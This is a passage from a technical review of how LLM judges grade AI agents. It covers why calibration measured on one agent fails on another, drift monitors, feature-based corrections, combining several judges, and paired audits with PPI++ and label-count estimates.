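| Coding | 5.20 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Web | 1.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

If the judge's error rates had been the same for every agent, the correction would still have increased the error on coding agents by about 50% to 70%. On web agents, it would have reduced the error slightly or made no difference. The actual ratios of corrected to uncorrected error were higher than in any of the 200 simulations of each kind, so noise can't explain the whole increase.

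Subtracting 1.71 from 5.20 doesn't give the exact share due to unequal error rates, because the simulated judges had different errors before the correction. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that a judge treats agents equally. In a separate simulation with invented agents, Li made the judge accept weaker agents' failures more often, and the ratio was 1.01. The leniency and the shrinkage both reduced the stronger agent's lead, so the uncorrected comparison was already about as wrong as the corrected one.

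Li could not make this check for customer service because each agent attempted every task four times, and the simulations assume one attempt. Noise probably played a large part there, since GPT-6 Sol's *J* on retail tasks was 0.11, and dividing by that multiplies any error by about nine.

In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, the correction used exact values for the old error rates. It still never recovered the true ranking in 250 runs, and its 95% confidence intervals contained an agent's true success rate only 1.6% of the time. Measuring the old error rates more precisely therefore can't solve the problem if the new agent's error rates are different.

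### Re-scoring old trajectories

A judge can also change over time, for example when its provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026; not the Li of the frozen-judge study) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a judge's scores for a product fall. The judge also regularly re-scores items from a fixed set that people have already labeled. If its scores on those items no longer relate to the human labels as they originally did, the monitor reports that the judge has changed. If only the scores for new outputs fall, it reports that the product has changed.

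The monitor worked well in tests on chat responses and summaries. When Yitao Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt lowered the scores, the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

The method works because the old items and their labels stay the same, so the judge's scores on them change only if the judge does. But this means it can't detect judging errors caused by a new agent's trajectories. Suppose a shop replaces GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and uses GPT-6 Sol as the judge. In Li's retail data, the recorded success rate would rise by 9 points while the judged rate fell by 17.8. The judge would still grade the old GPT-4o conversations as before, so the monitor would detect no change in the judge. The shop would then attribute the fall to the new agent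 and might withdraw it, even though it completes more tasks.

Li's follow-up on OpenHands shows the same gap in real data. To check whether the judges had changed since the main study, Li had them regrade 100 of the earlier patches before grading the new agents. They repeated 86% to 91% of their verdicts, about as many as in an earlier repeat test, so they were roughly as stable as before. Yet Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 23.0% of one OpenHands configuration's failures and 81.8% of another's.

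A fixed set is still useful because a judge that changes between grading the old agent and the new one adds error to the comparison.

### Evidence that calibration can carry over

Huang got a more encouraging result on AgentRewardBench with a correction that used the evaluator's verdict and the type of task to predict the probability that experts would call an attempt successful. Huang fitted the correction on three of the four agents and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each agent and for two evaluators, the rule-based checks and a GPT-4o-mini judge. Its predictions were better than the raw verdicts in all eight tests.

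Huang measured this with Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A raw verdict counts as a prediction of 0% or 100%, so every mistake gets the maximum penalty. More cautious probabilities can reduce the loss without ranking the agents correctly.

For example, agents A and B from earlier succeed on 50% and 45% of tasks, respectively. For A, 82% of the attempts the judge accepts and 11% of those it rejects are successes. Using these percentages as predictions for B reduces the Brier loss on B from 0.265 to 0.200, but they also imply that B succeeds on 55% of its tasks, so B still appears better than A.

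Huang's result therefore supports using calibration to judge how much to trust a verdict on a single attempt. It is consistent with Li's finding that corrected comparisons got worse on the same benchmark. Huang also cautions that the four agents attempted many of the same tasks, and that the correction would need to be tested separately on new models or different tasks.

Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on another agent may do less harm when the judge is better. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge of coding agents, this correction raised the average comparison error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. Li had Opus's verdicts on just 87% of the patches, but the difference from the other judges is large. It may be due to Opus's higher *J*. On the customer-service conversations, Opus's error rates imply a *J* of 0.47, averaged over the two agents, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for the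 other three judges. The correction still made Opus's coding comparisons worse on average, so there was no reason to use it.

### Adjusting for features of the output

A more flexible approach lets the correction depend on what the new agent produces. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chat models. Its method, ANCHOR, estimates where a new model would rank by human preference when only AI judges have compared it with older models.

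ANCHOR gives each model *i* a quality score θ(*i*). It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s is

σ(*c*[θ(*i*) − θ(*j*)] + *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The factor *c* measures how strongly the judge responds to the differences in quality that people perceive, and *h* is the judge's bias due to observed features of the two answers, such as length or formatting. Both people and judges have compared the older models, so those comparisons provide estimates of *c* and *h*.

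For example, suppose a new model is as good as an old one but writes longer answers, and the judge's preference for length makes *h* equal to 0.4. The judge will prefer the new model about 60% of the time. ANCHOR removes the 0.4 and gives the two models the same score. On data from Chatbot Arena, it estimated models' scores and positions in the human ranking more accurately than the methods Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared it with.

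This shows that a correction can carry over to a new model if it accounts for the right features. But the test measured human preferences between chat answers, whereas an agent's success depends on whether it completed the task. The method also assumes that the observed features capture every systematic bias that quality doesn't explain. A patch's length is easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure how plausible a wrong patch looks. If the correction leaves out plausibility, an agent with more plausible mistakes will get too high a score.

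### When the calibration data contain nothing similar

Even the right features don't help if the new agent does something that no earlier agent did. For example, if every earlier agent stopped within 20 steps, the calibration data can't show how often the judge errs on 60-step trajectories. ANCHOR avoids this problem by assuming that the new model's combinations of features already occur in the older comparisons.

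Without that assumption, it may only be possible to give a range for the agent's success rate. In an example by Ameur and colleagues, the calibration data cover 80% of an agent's trajectories, and the successes among them make up 44.5% of all its trajectories. The data are therefore consistent with any success rate from 44.5%, if all the remaining trajectories failed, to 64.5%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%, but assuming that the judge was as accurate on the remaining trajectories as on short ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

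More calibration data helps only slowly when there are many kinds of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures of each. With 600 labels, the kinds that met this requirement made up only 21% of the new agent's trajectories on average. With 4,800 labels they made up 80%, but the corrected success rate was still off by 7.7 points on average. Labeling a random 12% of the new agent's own trajectories reduced the average error to about 2 points.

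### Combining several judges

Another remedy is to use several judges, whose errors might cancel. This worked in Li's customer-service data, where three judges favored Claude and the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, favored GPT-4o. When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the comparison error was 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities of success gave errors of 1.1 and 0.7 points.

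How ties were counted mattered, because the judges split two to two on 27% of conversations. Counting a tie as a success exaggerated Claude's retail lead by 8.3 points. Li tried these rules after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a rule beforehand might not have picked the one that worked best.

Combining judges helped less with coding agents, because all three judges were more lenient toward the stronger agents. A majority vote gave an average comparison error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than 3.8 for single judges. Averaging the judges' probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points, but their combined errors still depended on the agent.

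Bodhwani and colleagues found that averaging four judges' scores did not help rank agents with similar success rates. The average put the wrong agent ahead in 27 of 87 close pairs, as many as the best single judge did. The researchers attribute this to shared errors, since the judges' scores were highly correlated. Their other results fit that explanation less well, because different scoring methods often reversed different pairs. Averaging judges also can't remove noise in the recorded outcomes.

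Leaving some pairs unranked did help. When Bodhwani and colleagues ranked only the close pairs whose judge scores differed by more than the sampling noise, the share of wrong orders fell to 14.8%, but more than half of the close pairs went unranked.

In theory, one can estimate three judges' error rates and the success rate without any labels, using only the judges' patterns of agreement. If their errors are independent, the judges agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to whether the attempt succeeded. The method fails when judges share errors, because shared errors also produce agreement. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, making the judges' errors more dependent raised the method's average error from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With labels on a random 10% of trajectories, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

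### The paired audit

Li recommends labeling a sample of the new comparison instead of reusing old error rates. A paired audit works as follows.

1. Draw tasks at random from the full set.
2. Get reference labels for both agents on each of these tasks, by running tests, checking the final database or asking experts.
3. For each task, subtract the old agent's result from the new agent's. This gives +1 if only the new agent succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is an estimate of the true difference.
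4. Have the judge grade both agents on all the tasks, and use its verdicts to adjust for an unusual sample.

Suppose an audit labels 80 of 250 tasks, and the labels show the new agent 5 points ahead on those 80. The judge scores it 10 points ahead on the same 80 tasks but only 6 points ahead on all 250. This suggests that the sample happened to favor the new agent, so the 5-point estimate should come down by some fraction of the 4-point difference. If that fraction is one quarter, the estimate becomes 5 − 1 = 4 points.

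Even a judge that is far too lenient toward the new agent does not bias this estimate. Its leniency affects both the 10 and the 6, which are equal on average over repeated random samples. The adjustment therefore averages zero for any fraction chosen in advance, and its only purpose is to reduce random error. PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, chooses the fraction from the data.

Li tested such audits on tasks that already had labels, by pretending to know only some of the labels. The next table shows the average width, in percentage points, of the 95% interval for the difference between two agents, with 80 audited tasks.

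| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Labels and judge, full adjustment | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Labels and judge, PPI++ | 14.2 | 13.8 |

Using PPI++ narrowed the interval by about 5% for coding agents and 13% for web agents. Applying the full adjustment gave a wider interval than ignoring the judge. The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about 94% of the time for both kinds of agent, close to the intended 95%. With only 20 audited tasks, that share fell to about 90%, so Li suggests a rough minimum of 40.

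Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts did much worse. They contained the true difference in 80% of the coding comparisons, 77% of the web comparisons, 75% of the airline customer service comparisons, and 50% of the retail customer service comparisons.

Li also tried two shortcuts. Labeling more of the tasks on which the judge gave the two agents different verdicts produced an interval of 15.0 points on coding tasks, no better than using labels alone. The other shortcut was to estimate the judge's *J* from the audited trajectories and divide the judged difference by it. For web agents, this method's typical error stayed near 6 points however many tasks were audited, compared with 1.8 points for PPI++ with 160 audited tasks.

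The audit depends on accurate labels. If the experts or tests that supply them make more mistakes on one agent than on another, the estimate will be biased too.

### Why the judge saves so little labeling

A good judge can save more work when estimating one agent's success rate than when comparing two versions of an agent. Lee and colleagues show that combining human labels with grades from a sufficiently accurate judge can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Comparison is harder because the two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ can show which is better, and the judge's errors on the other tasks add noise.

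Li derives how much this reduces the benefit for a judge with equal error rates and equally noisy verdicts on both versions. Suppose the judge's verdicts are worth a certain percentage of extra labels when estimating one version's success rate. For a comparison, that percentage is multiplied by

(1 − *r*)/(1 − *e*),

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks, and *e* is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If *r* is 0.6 and the errors are unrelated, the benefit is only 40% as large. If the judge tends to make the same error on both versions, so that *e* is 0.4, some of the noise cancels and the benefit is 67% as large.

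In the coding data, *r* was about 0.6. Under ideal conditions, using a judge's verdicts was equivalent to having about 13% more labels for a single version, but only 8% more for a comparison. Having 8% more labels narrows an interval by about 4%, so the small saving in the audits is expected.

Li gives an example of how many labels a real decision might need. Two versions differ by 5 points and have different results on 25% of tasks, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The judge is as informative as the typical web judge.

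| What the team wants to know | Tasks to label without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is better on a set of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| Which version is better on a set of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Which version is better on future tasks of the same kind | 778 | 613 |

Each task needs a label for both versions. For a fixed set of 300 tasks, the judge reduces the number of tasks to label by 15, or 7%. Detecting the difference for future tasks requires labeling many more, because even labeling the whole set leaves uncertainty about tasks outside it. A benchmark of 300 or 500 tasks is therefore too small to detect this difference reliably for future tasks, with or without a judge.

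Since half of Li's 20 coding pairs differed by less than 5 points, many real upgrades would need even more labels. Where tests already exist, as in SWE-bench, running them on every task makes more sense. Where experts have to review each attempt, Li suggests using the judge to decide which comparisons are worth auditing.

### Stopping early and ranking many agents

Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if a team checks the results as labels come in and stops once one agent is clearly ahead, because each check is another chance for random error to produce a misleading result. Ameur and colleagues simulated an audit that recalculated a 95% interval after every one of 3,000 attempts. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, which is designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5% of runs but was wider. A team can avoid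 the extra width by deciding the size of the audit in advance and waiting until it is complete to check the results.

With more than two agents, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range of possible ranks for each. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents shown to be better than it. Its worst is the total number of agents minus the number shown to be worse than it. The next table applies this to four invented agents, using intervals adjusted for comparing all four at once.

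| Agent | Interval for success rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| W | 70% to 78% | 1 to 2 |
| X | 66% to 74% | 1 to 3 |
| Y | 61% to 69% | 2 to 3 |
| Z | 48% to 56% | 4 |

W's interval lies entirely above Y's, so W is better than Y, but X could be better than W or worse than Y. Ranking the agents by the midpoints of their intervals would hide this uncertainty about X. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, where the data narrowed each agent's success rate only to a range, the ranges of possible ranks contained every agent's true rank in all 1,000 runs. Rankings based on midpoints never recovered the exact order.

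The intervals also have to allow for related tasks. If an agent does well on one problem from a software project, it may do well on others from the same project, so ten such problems provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. In a simulation of eight equally good agents, treating all problems as unrelated led to at least one false claim of a difference in 18.8% of runs. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

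A leading agent's range of possible ranks can be very wide. Huang compared the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, weighting each software project equally and adjusting for making all 45 comparisons at once. The data did not establish a difference between any two submissions, so each could have any rank from 1 to 10 within the group.
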